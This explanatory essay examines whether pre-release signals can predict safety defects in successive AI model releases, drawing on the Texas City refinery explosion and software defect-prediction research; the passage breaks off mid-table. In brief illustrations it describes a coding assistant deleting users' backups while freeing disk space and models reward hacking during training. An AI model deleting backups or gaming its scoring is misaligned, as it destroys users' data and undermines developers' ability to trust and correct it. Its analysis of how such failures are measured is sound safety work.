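# Leading indicators of safety defects across successive AI model releases

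## What a leading indicator is, and what can go wrong in a model release

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before failures come to light, so it can help predict them. A lagging indicator is a count of failures that have already happened. Both terms have long been used in refinery and chemical plant safety, where managers wanted some warning before an explosion.

AI developers have a related problem, because they replace their models often and each new version can misbehave in ways its predecessor did not, or stop misbehaving in ways it did. They learn about many of these changes from users after release. The question is whether anything they could measure before release would predict which kinds of bad behaviour a new version will show in use, and whether each kind will be more or less common than before. Software engineers have long asked whether defects in ordinary programs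 can be predicted from signals such as code churn (the amount of code that programmers add, change or delete between two versions).

### Defects and failures

A release is a version of a model, with its instructions, tools and filters, that a developer deploys to replace an earlier one. A safety defect is a property of a release that causes harmful or unauthorised behaviour under some conditions of use. A failure is an occasion when a defect causes such behaviour.

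Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes a user's backups when asked to free up disk space. The defect exists at launch, before anyone has made that request, but the first failure occurs only when the assistant deletes someone's backups. If the developer then adds a filter that blocks every deletion in backup folders, the new release no longer has the defect, even though the model's tendency may be unchanged. This is because a defect is defined as a property of the whole system that users interact with, not of the model alone.

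Defects need to be distinguished from failures because the number of failures depends on the users as well as on the release. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of conversations in which some condition *c* arises, and *q*(*c*) the chance that the release misbehaves when it does. The overall failure rate is the sum of *p*(*c*) × *q*(*c*) over all conditions. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request to free up disk space, and the assistant deletes backups in 20% of those conversations. That is 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. The next release deletes backups only 10% of the time, but it is popular with system administrators, and the request now appears in one conversation in 2,500. Failures double to 4 per 100,000 even though the defect has halved.

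### What changes between two releases

A new release may differ from the old one at any of several points, and developers can measure different things at each.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers can track how well it predicts and can sample from saved intermediate versions, but the model does not yet behave like the assistant users will meet, so behavioural tests give little direct evidence about that assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the responses they want. They can inspect these examples, and behavioural tests start to become informative. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Developers can search the large record of attempts for signs of reward hacking, which is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

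The remaining changes are to system instructions, tools and filters, and need no training. System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that block certain requests or responses. A developer can change any of these in an afternoon, even after launch, and a new tool can put the model in situations where nobody has observed it.

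A signal from early in this sequence leaves time for repairs, but it describes something that will change further before release. A test of the complete candidate (the assembled version that the developer is considering for release) is much closer to what users will get, but it arrives when the launch date is near and retraining is expensive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' published safety protocols in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. These evaluations mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and don't measure how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

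### The prediction problem

The releases are numbered in order, and *k* is the newest. Before release *k* goes out, the developer measures a signal *s*ₖ on the candidate. Once the release is in use, the developer observes an outcome *y*ₖ. A convenient outcome is the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of responses that a fixed grading procedure labels as a given kind of misbehaviour. The grader may be a person or another model, provided that its instructions stay the same across releases. *H*ₖ₋₁ is what the developer already knew from earlier releases, above all the last observed rate, *y*ₖ₋₁.

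Now compare two forecasts of *y*ₖ. One, *f*, uses the signal together with the history; the other, *g*, is the best available forecast from the history alone. With *L* as a measure of how bad a forecasting error is and *E* as the average over many releases, the signal is useful only if

*E*[*L*(*f*(*s*ₖ, *H*ₖ₋₁), *y*ₖ)] < *E*[*L*(*g*(*H*ₖ₋₁), *y*ₖ)].

The simplest choice of *g* is the previous-rate baseline, which forecasts that the new release will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. This baseline is harder to beat than it looks. Suppose the last release misbehaved in 40 responses per 100,000 and the signal predicts 30 for the next. If the true figure is 24, the signal is off by 6 and the baseline by 16. If the true figure is 38, the signal is off by 8 and the baseline by 2, so the developer would have done better to ignore the signal, even though it correctly predicted a fall. Directional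 accuracy, meaning how often a forecast is right about whether a rate will rise or fall, is therefore a separate score from the size of the error.

The candidate that produced *s*ₖ may not be the release that produces *y*ₖ. A worrying signal can lead the developer to retrain the model or add a filter, and if the failures then never occur, a good warning looks like a false alarm. New kinds of misbehaviour pose a harder problem. If release *k* is the first to have some tool, there is no earlier rate of misuse for that tool, so the baseline can't be used. A leading indicator would be most useful in this case, but there is also the least history to test it on.

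### An indicator that improved before an explosion

An indicator can mislead people if nobody has checked it against the hazard they fear, as happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a processing unit after maintenance, and for over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while none flowed out. The tower's level gauge showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid escaped through the relief valves and out of a vent stack, forming a vapour cloud that ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official inquiry, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

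The stack vented to the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned off escaping material. That design dated from the 1950s, so the defect, as defined above, was about half a century old. The inquiry counted eight earlier incidents involving the same system, three of which were not in any BP database.

BP's managers judged safety largely by the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 employees). In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting senior executive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's leadership considered intervening further at the site but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in the year so far "may be the best ever".

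A second inquiry looked at BP's safety management as a whole. BP set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) on the Chemical Safety Board's urgent recommendation. It is usually called the Baker panel after its leader, former Secretary of State James A. Baker. The panel separated personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. Gloves and training in hazard recognition lower the injury rate but don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. The panel concluded that BP's injury rates "were not predictive of process safety performance" at its five U.S. refineries. BP's own count of incidents of lost containment, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, moved in the opposite direction from the injury rates, rising at Texas City from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and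 607 in 2004.

The problem with BP's injury rate was that it tracked a different hazard, not that it was a lagging indicator. The Baker panel also classes lost containment as lagging, since each incident is a failure that has already happened. But whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event in question, and a count of leaks, which lags behind the leaks themselves, may still give warning of an explosion.

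The panel's own example of a leading indicator, overdue equipment inspections, was not especially reliable either. Texas City reported 8,050 overdue inspections in 2000, 1,641 in 2003 and 1,788 in 2004. The small rise between 2003 and 2004 concealed larger changes. Overdue inspections of pressure vessels rose from 548 to 696 and those of tanks from 9 to 342, but a drop in overdue relief valve inspections, from 565 to 263, offset much of the increase. Another BP refinery, Cherry Point in Washington State, reported no overdue inspections for 2002, although BP's auditors had found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels past their inspection dates that year. The refinery may have cleared the backlog before the year's count, but the panel doubted that its figures were valid.

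The rise in loss-of-containment incidents at Texas City also does not prove that this was the right count to watch, because people studied the refinery because it exploded. The same count rose at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, between 2003 and 2005. Judging how well it predicts serious accidents would require following many refineries where it rose and many where it did not.

British regulators had encountered the problem earlier. After three incidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) criticised the company for inferring too much from injury figures, and began working with the chemical industry on better measures. In the resulting guide, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), HSE asks companies to pair a leading indicator with a lagging one for every critical control, which it calls "dual assurance". The lagging indicator shows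 when a control has failed to deliver its outcome, and includes near misses. The leading indicator is a routine check that people are carrying out the actions the control depends on, such as testing an alarm on schedule.

This is a more modest idea than a forecast, because HSE presumes that a company already has suitable controls and needs to know whether they still work. The nearest equivalent in a model release would be a daily check that a filter is running. Such checks are useful, but they require a list of the controls that contain each hazard, and developers often have no such list for behaviour that a model learned in training. A signal that isn't tied to a known control can be justified only by what it predicts. Even for refineries, where indicators are tied to known controls, the Baker panel warned that leading indicators "are not absolutely predictive", since equipment with up-to-date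 inspections can still fail.

### Ranking, forecasting and deciding

People ask three different things of an indicator, and an indicator can be good enough for one of them and useless for another.

The least demanding use of a leading indicator is ranking where to look. A safety team with time to investigate five behaviours out of fifty only needs the real problems to rank near the top, and the numbers behind the ranking can be badly off. The indicator must still track the right hazard. The U.S. workplace safety regulator, OSHA, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents like the one at Texas City.

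Forecasting a rate requires more than ranking behaviours. The developer wants an estimate of how often a given misbehaviour will appear, say in 30 of every 100,000 responses, with a realistic uncertainty range. The forecast must also be compared with the previous-rate baseline. A signal that reliably ranks the worst behaviours first may add nothing if the last release's rates already give the same order and more accurate estimates.

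Deciding whether to release a model also requires a threshold and a view about which mistake is worse, since holding back a sound model and launching a dangerous one have very different consequences. In the December 2025 edition of its policy comparison, METR counted twelve published company policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. A forecast that is accurate on average can still be a poor basis for a release decision if its rare large errors fall on the most harmful behaviours.

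Attaching consequences to a number also changes how people treat it. The Texas City refinery aimed to close 90% of its process safety action items on time. It closed 95% on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible said the rate had fallen since the company dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as one of its main risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". People will be under at least as much pressure when an indicator determines whether a model launches, and a developer who has tested the indicator only as a research measurement does not yet know how well it works under that pressure.

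## How software engineers predict where faults will appear

Software teams rarely have time to test every part of a large program equally, so engineers have long tried to predict which parts are most likely to contain faults, a practice researchers call defect prediction. It depends on each fault being in an identifiable piece of code that a programmer can repair. Faults in a trained model may not be localised in this way.

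### From past faults to a ranked list

*Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) describes a method for building a predictor, based on five Microsoft products. A team first chooses a unit of code, which could be a file, a single change, or a binary (a compiled program file such as a Windows .exe or .dll). Smaller units leave less code to search once the predictor has flagged one, but the team must be able to match each past failure to a unit. The researchers chose binaries because Microsoft's records linked failures to them.

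The team then counts the past defects in each unit by working backwards from repairs. A customer reports a crash, a programmer fixes it, and the version history shows which unit the programmer changed. Open-source projects often have patchier records, so researchers find repairs by searching the programmers' notes for words such as "bug" or "fix". They then trace the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them, although this process mislabels some changes.

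The team then computes metrics for each unit, which fall into two broad families. Product metrics describe the code itself, such as its length or the number of possible paths through a function. Process metrics describe how people produced the code, such as how much they changed it (code churn), how recently they changed it, and how many of them worked on it. The team fits a statistical model that relates the metrics to the past defect counts, computes the same metrics for the units of the next version, and ranks those units by predicted defects. Testers start with the highest-ranked units.

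Fault prediction can work well across successive releases. Nagappan, Ball and Zeller cite research by Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell on two large systems with up to 17 releases. In each new release, the 20% of files that their prediction model ranked highest contained between 71% and 92% of the defects. Engineers found these defects before release, and they were not failures reported by customers.

Such a list ranks files but does not forecast how many failures customers will report. Even an accurate count of defects would predict that number poorly, because many defects almost never cause a failure. Adams examined eight large systems in 1984 and found that only 2% of their defects would each cause a failure more often than once every 50 years on average.

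### Code churn in Windows Server 2003

Engineers use churn, the amount that code changes, to predict faults because every change is a chance to make a mistake, and code that people keep changing is probably code they are struggling to get right. In 2005, Nagappan and Ball tested this idea in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, using Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The software contained 44.97 million lines of code in 2,465 binaries. For each binary, they measured how much the code changed between the original version and the service pack, and compared this with the service pack's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines.

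Their main idea was to measure churn relative to something else, usually the size of the binary. In an invented example, programmers added or changed 4,000 lines of a 200,000-line graphics library and 1,000 lines of a 5,000-line printer driver. The library has four times as much absolute churn, but its relative churn is only 2%, compared with 20% for the driver. An engineer who believes that heavily reworked code is risky would worry more about the driver.

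Nagappan and Ball defined eight relative measures. In the table below, "churned" lines are lines programmers added or changed, and "lines worked on" also includes deleted lines. "Weeks of churn" is the total time that programmers had the files open for editing. The rank correlation would be 1 if ranking the binaries by the measure gave the same order as ranking them by defect density, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

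| Relative churn measure | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Churned lines / total lines | 0.883 |
| Files churned / number of files | 0.868 |
| Deleted lines / total lines | 0.798 |
| Weeks of churn / number of files | 0.729 |
| Lines worked on / weeks of churn | 0.374 |
| Number of changes / files churned | 0.288 |
| Churned lines / deleted lines | 0.288 |
| Lines worked on / number of changes | 0.262 |

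The weaker measures served partly as cross-checks. For example, the share of churned lines can't distinguish new features from repairs, but a high ratio of churned to deleted lines suggests that programmers were adding a feature.

An equation fitted to all eight relative measures accounted for 81% of the variation in defect density (R² = 0.811). An equation using absolute measures, such as the raw number of churned lines, accounted for only 5% (R² = 0.052). The researchers also fitted the relative model to a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict defect density in the remaining 820. The predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.929, and three more random splits gave similar results.

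Finally, Nagappan and Ball tested whether the eight measures could separate fault-prone binaries from the rest. They counted a binary as fault-prone if its defect density was at or above a cut-off slightly below the average. Their headline accuracy of 89.0% is for the binaries used to fit the model, but the model did about as well on the 820 they had set aside, classifying 735 correctly (89.6%). These figures are hard to judge because Nagappan and Ball don't report how many binaries were fault-prone. If 80% were in one class, always guessing that class would be right 80% of the time.

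This test also differs from predicting defects before a launch. The 820 test binaries came from the same service pack as the other 1,645, so the model was fitted using data on how defects in that release related to churn. Before a launch, nobody has that data, and a developer must assume that the relationship from the previous release still holds.

### When churn and defects share a denominator

The most successful measures divide churn by the size of the binary, and defect density also divides defects by size. This shared divisor can make the two correlate even if churn and defects are unrelated.

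If the two invented binaries each had 10 defects, the graphics library would have 0.05 defects per thousand lines and the printer driver would have 2. The driver would rank higher on both relative churn and defect density only because it is smaller, since it had less absolute churn than the library and the same number of defects. The agreement between the two measures would therefore not be evidence that relative churn predicts defects.

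Dividing both churn and defects by total lines can make the two ratios correlate even when churn contains no information about defects. Suppose churned lines *C*, defects *D* and total lines *L* are independent, and their logarithms all have the same variance *v*. The logarithms of the ratios are log *C* − log *L* and log *D* − log *L*, and each has variance 2*v*. Their covariance is *v*, because log *L* appears in both, so their correlation is *v*/(2*v*), or 0.5.

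In real binaries, churn and defects generally increase with size. If both grew exactly in proportion to size, dividing by size would remove its influence without inflating the correlation. But when both grow more slowly than size, small binaries have high ratios of both churn and defects to size, which inflates the correlation between the two ratios.

The published correlations are consistent with some inflation. They range from 0.73 to 0.88 for the four measures that divide by total lines or by the number of files, and from 0.26 to 0.37 for the other four. But the same pattern would appear if the share of code that programmers rework really is what matters, so the table can't distinguish between the two explanations. The comparison with absolute measures can't either, because the outcome was still defects per thousand lines. Raw churn is badly suited to predicting that rate, even if it predicts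 the number of defects quite well. A better test, which Nagappan and Ball don't report, would predict the number of defects from the number of churned lines, with code size as a separate variable.

Churn may still be useful, since later work on Windows found a signal without using defect density as the outcome. But the size of the 2005 correlations is weak evidence of how strong that signal is.

### Which metrics predict best

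Microsoft researchers later compared several kinds of metric on Windows Vista. For each, they reported precision (the share of flagged binaries that were defect-prone) and recall (the share of defect-prone binaries that the prediction model flagged).

| Metrics used to predict defect-prone binaries in Vista | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Change bursts | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
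| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies on other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Defects found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Churn and complexity have almost the same precision, but churn identifies many more of the defect-prone binaries. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, has high precision but misses nearly half of the defect-prone binaries. Defects found before release have the lowest precision in the table, which weakens the case for using problems found in testing to predict where customers will have problems.

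The strong result for organisational structure is perhaps the most surprising, because these metrics ignore the content of the code. They record how many engineers edited a binary, how many of those engineers have since left the company, and how far down the hierarchy one can find a single manager whose organisation made most of the edits. In an example from Zimmermann's *Cross-project defect prediction*, 32 engineers made 250 edits to a binary, and 190 of those edits came from the organisation under one manager, two levels below the top. The metrics are based on the expectation that code is safer when one close-knit group owns it. A company needs detailed employee records to compute them.

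The change-burst figures come from *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, by Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues. A change burst is a run of changes to the same component with only short gaps between them. For example, a burst might be defined as at least three changes, each no more than three builds after the last. If programmers then changed a component in builds 10, 11, 13, 20 and 21 of Windows, the first three changes would form a burst, but the last two would be too few. For each of 3,404 Vista binaries, the researchers measured the number, size and timing of its bursts, along with the people and the amount of churn involved. The outcome was whether a binary was defect-prone, so these results don't suffer from a shared denominator, although larger binaries may well have more bursts and more defects simply because they are larger.

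The 91.1% and 92.0% somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried every combination of gap and burst size from 1 to 10 and reported the best. Precision on Vista didn't fall far with other settings, but the best settings were different for each program studied. On Windows Server 2003, precision was 74.4% and recall was 88.0%. On Eclipse, an open-source programming environment, they were 67.0% and 51.0%, so the method missed about half of the defective packages.

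The researchers attribute the weak Eclipse result to differences in how programmers add changes. At Microsoft, a change had to pass extensive tests and reviews before it entered the main version of Windows, so a burst of further changes suggested that something was wrong. Eclipse programmers could add changes whenever they liked, so a burst might just reflect someone's normal way of working. This is only a plausible explanation, because Eclipse differs from Windows in many other ways. If it is right, a company could weaken the signal by changing its review process, even if the quality of its code stayed the same.

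O'Reilly's *Making Software* presents the Vista comparison with the caution that the evidence is from Microsoft, specifically from Windows. For a broader test, Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020), in *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, collected 722,471 commits (recorded changes) from 700 open-source Java projects. With their best type of model, process metrics gave a median recall of 98%, and product metrics 44%. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen defective file higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 95% for process metrics and 54% for product metrics, where guessing would give 50%.

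The researchers also trained models on these projects' earlier releases and tested them on the last three. The results were similar, and they suggest why product metrics predict poorly. A file's length and complexity change little between releases, so a model that relies on them keeps flagging the same files. Among files that had been defective in the earlier releases but no longer were, the product-metric models wrongly flagged about 80%, and the process-metric models almost none. A prediction that mostly repeats the previous release's result is of little use to a developer, which is also why a forecast of misbehaviour must beat the previous-rate baseline.

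I suspect the gap between process and product metrics is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The dataset pairs each defective version of a file with its repaired version, which is labeled "clean". The two may differ by only a few lines, so their product metrics are nearly the same, but the file's history, which process metrics measure, has changed between the defect and the repair. Majumder and colleagues also found no significant difference between process and product metrics in how many defects a programmer would find by reading only the first 20% of the code.

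### Using a predictor on another project

A new project has no past defects to train a prediction model on, and a model trained on an older project may not transfer to it. Zimmermann and his colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, using data from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, Eclipse and parts of Windows. They counted a prediction as successful if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Of 622 combinations, 21 (3.4%) succeeded.

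A model trained on one project did not always predict defects well in a similar project. Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers, and a model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with 76% precision and 88% recall. A model trained on Internet Explorer predicted defects in Firefox with only 54% precision and 4% recall. The 75% threshold is fairly demanding, and some models that failed presumably came close, but 4% recall would also fail a much lower threshold.

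The same problem appeared within a single company in the 2006 research on five Microsoft products. No metric correlated with customer-reported defects in all five. When Nagappan and colleagues applied each product's model to the other four, only 4 of the 20 pairings gave a significant correlation on either of two tests. Even within one product, the results could be unstable when there were few binaries. Five random splits of one such product gave correlations between predicted and actual defects ranging from −0.82 to 0.98.

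Precision and recall also don't measure the consequences of mistakes. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while a missed defect may require an emergency repair after customers have been harmed. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 published methods for predicting defects across projects, using data on 67 software products. It also compared them with simply treating everything as defective, which requires no model.

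One of Herbold's three cost measures adds 1 point for each false alarm and 15 for each missed defect, then divides the total by the number of units, so lower scores are better. Published estimates of this ratio run from 15 to 50. The simple rule of treating everything as defective scored an average of 0.53 in one collection of products and 0.72 in the other. The best-ranked method, which was designed to minimise this kind of score, averaged 1.30 and 0.82. It ranked slightly ahead of the simple rule only because Herbold ranked methods product by product instead of by their averages. Across all three cost measures, no method outperformed the rule.

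The rule does so well because missing a defect costs 15 times as much as an unnecessary review. If a unit has probability *p* of containing a defect, reviewing it wastes 1 − *p* on average, and skipping it costs 15*p*. Skipping saves money only if 15*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/16, or about 6%. In Herbold's two collections, 34% and 17% of the units were defective. For a model to save money, fewer than about 6% of the units it marked as clean could be defective, and models borrowed from other projects were seldom that accurate.

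A team that can't review everything has to choose where to start, so Herbold also measured how many defects it would find by reviewing the first 20% of the code. The simple rule of reviewing everything gives every unit the same score, so he broke ties by putting the smallest units first. Reviewing in that order found 34% of the defects in one collection and 32% in the other, and none of the 26 methods did significantly better. The methods' rankings on cost had almost no relationship to their rankings on the usual statistical scores (a correlation of −0.05). These results cover only models borrowed from other projects. A model trained on a project's own history might save money, but that would need to be tested.

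### Experience in practice

There is much more evidence about how well predictors perform on old data than about what happens when developers use them. Some evidence about their use comes from one of the five Microsoft products, whose team routinely measured the complexity of its code and simplified whatever looked too complicated. In that product, only one of the many complexity metrics, the length of the longest function, still correlated with customer-reported defects, and the defects were spread more evenly across the code. Nagappan, Ball and Zeller think the metrics stopped predicting defects because the team was already acting on them. This is only one product, but if they are right, a metric can be a useful warning sign even when it no longer correlates with defects.

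Majumder and colleagues cite Parnin and Orso's warning that programmers will ignore a code-checking tool if it produces too many false alarms before it finds something of interest. They therefore counted the false alarms a programmer would meet before reaching the first real defect. With process metrics, the number was often close to zero. This is encouraging, but they calculated it from past data and did not observe programmers using the tool.

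In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2020) tested ten beliefs about which code is risky, taken from an earlier survey of practitioners with 395 responses. For each release of 37 open-source projects, they checked whether the files that a belief would single out had more defects in the following six months. Two beliefs had strong support: that larger changes are more likely to introduce bugs, which 57% of respondents accepted, and that files are riskier when their main contributors wrote a smaller share of them, which only 30% accepted. The most popular belief, that files with a complicated history of changes tend to be buggy, was accepted by 76% but had weaker support in the data.

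Most of the effects held in some releases but not in others, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to predict the next release. Only 24% of the projects ever supported all ten beliefs, and those projects did so in only 10% to 36% of their releases. Support was also more likely to fade than to grow as a project matured. Shrikanth and Menzies suggest that mistaken beliefs survive because a developer may remember something that was true of an earlier project or an earlier release of the same one.

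*Will It Break in Production?* (De Rosa and Liguori, 2026) used 83 metrics and more than 4,000 faults in Python software to predict which existing faults would escape testing and appear only after release. Its best models identified between 85% and 90% of the faults that escaped. The most informative metrics included the age of the code, the activity of its developers, the size of its files and classes, and its churn, which is still among the best signals available 21 years after the Windows Server research. Large language models did worse on the same task.

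The results are weaker than the recall suggests. De Rosa and Liguori report F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.73. F1 combines recall and precision, the share of warnings that are correct, into one number. Together with the recall, these scores imply a precision of about 61%. Their dataset has roughly equal numbers of faults that escaped testing and faults that testing caught. If the data used to evaluate the models were split the same way, predicting that every fault will escape would give an F1 score of 0.67, not far below the models' scores. In real projects, testing catches most faults. If only one fault in ten escaped and the models otherwise performed as before, their precision would fall to about 15%.

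## Which software signals carry over to trained systems

Defect prediction relies on five conditions that ordinary programs usually meet:

- The program divides into units, such as files or binaries, that programmers can change separately.
- Each fault sits in one unit, or at most a few.
- Each version has many units, so a statistical model has enough examples to learn from.
- The version history links each repair to the change that made it necessary.
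- The risk of a fault grows with the amount of change.

An AI release combines ordinary software, which routes requests, assembles instructions, applies filters and runs tools, with a trained network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights adjusted during training. The ordinary software meets these conditions about as well as any other program, but the network fails most of them.

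### Looking for units inside a network

A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a number. A round of training normally adjusts weights throughout the network, whereas a programmer can edit a printer driver without changing the graphics library. The share of churned lines was the best predictor of defect density in Windows Server 2003, but the equivalent share for a network, the fraction of weights that changed, would be close to 100% for almost every release.

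The whole model could be the unit instead, but each release would then supply only one example. Nagappan and Ball had 2,465 binaries from a single version of Windows. A developer releasing six models a year would need about 400 years to collect as many examples.

A more promising choice is to treat each kind of misbehaviour as a unit, so a developer who tracks fifty kinds gets fifty examples per release. All fifty behaviours depend on the same weights, and one change in training can affect many of them together. The examples are therefore not independent, and they provide less evidence than fifty binaries would.

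Linking repairs to causes is harder in trained networks than in ordinary software. Software researchers commonly use the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, which *An Exploratory Study on Just-in-Time Multi-Programming-Language Bug Prediction* (2024) also uses. It finds the earlier change that last touched the lines a repair modified. In a network, the last training step touched nearly every weight, so the same search would identify that step as the source of every fault. A developer could retrain the model without a suspect dataset and see whether the misbehaviour disappears, but that takes far more computation than searching a version history.

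### Entanglement

Even if a developer knows exactly what changed in training, the effects may appear somewhere else. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper is about systems that learn to make predictions from many input signals. If the data for one signal changes, the weights on all the others may change too.

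For example, if flats cost on average £2,000 per square metre plus £20,000 per room, and have on average one room per 20 square metres, a model trained on floor area alone learns a weight of £3,000 per square metre, because floor area also stands in for the number of rooms. If the developer adds the number of rooms to the data, the weight on floor area falls to £2,000 per square metre, even though the floor area data hasn't changed.

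Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to learning settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". They also warn that improving one model can make a combination of models worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other models. They drew on engineering experience and did not measure how large such effects usually are. The word "everything" in the principle is an exaggeration, since many of the changes will be too small to matter.

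Churn helps locate faults in software, but because of entanglement, the amount of new training data doesn't help locate them in a model. In Windows, a heavily changed binary was a good place to look for faults because a change to a binary mostly puts that binary at risk. In a trained model, a batch of medical conversations could alter how the model writes code, and researchers have found that fine-tuning on one narrow task can produce misbehaviour in unrelated areas. A large batch of new data might justify more testing overall, but it would not help a safety team choose which behaviours to investigate.

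Sculley and colleagues suggested monitoring a system's predictions for changes as they occur, with separate measurements for different slices of the data. This measures what the model does directly, instead of inferring it from what the developer changed.

### Underspecification

Entanglement concerns the effects of a change, but two models can also behave differently when the developer has changed nothing of substance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out tests, which consist of examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

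One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early days, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 4 fit them as well as *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 10. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. Under the standard equations, however, about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak if *D* is 4, and about 36% if *D* is 10. Because the early data fit both pairs equally well, the forecast depends on arbitrary choices, such as the starting guess for *D*.

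D'Amour and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT from the same pretrained model, varying only the seed and the way they set the initial values. They tested all the copies on ordinary images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and on harder images.

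| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

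The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, although for BiT it correlated moderately (0.47) with accuracy on ObjectNet.

Language models varied in a similar way. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers also measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others.

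These results show that measures based on the amount of change can miss differences in behaviour. Any two of the ResNet-50 copies were trained on the same data with the same code, so data churn and code churn between them are both zero, yet they behave differently on hard images. Low churn therefore doesn't guarantee that behaviour has stayed the same.

This evidence comes from small, old models, and the tests measured accuracy and stereotyping, not dangerous behaviour. The variation between seeds might be smaller or larger in current models. Training a large model 50 times to find out would be extremely expensive, and a developer who trains it once can't see how it would have behaved with other seeds.

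Another defect of the distance between two sets of weights, a natural substitute for code churn, is that it can be large even when the network's behavior has not changed. The usual measure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One multiplies its input by 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2, and the other multiplies its input by 5 and has an outgoing weight of 3. If the two swap places, the network gives the same output for every input, but the weights change from (1, 5, 2, 3) to (5, 1, 3, 2). That is a distance of about 5.8, nearly as large as the distance from the original weights to zero (6.2).

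A tiny change to a model can have a large effect on its behavior. If a model refuses requests whenever an internal score is above zero, and thousands of common requests score 0.01, lowering that score by 0.02 makes the model stop refusing all of them.

When a developer fine-tunes a new release from the previous one, neurons are unlikely to swap places, so the distance between the two releases' weights might carry some information about changes in misbehaviour. Testing this would require comparing weight distances with changes in misbehaviour over many pairs of releases.

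### Neuron coverage

Software researchers have also tried to adapt test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, to neural networks. Coverage matters in ordinary software because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. The share of code run is nearly useless as a measure for a network, because the program performs the same multiplications for every input, so even a poor set of tests runs almost all the code.

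In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

NC(*T*, *t*) = (number of neurons in *N* whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*).

Consider an invented network with four neurons, whose outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Neuron | Output for test A | Output for test B |
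|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
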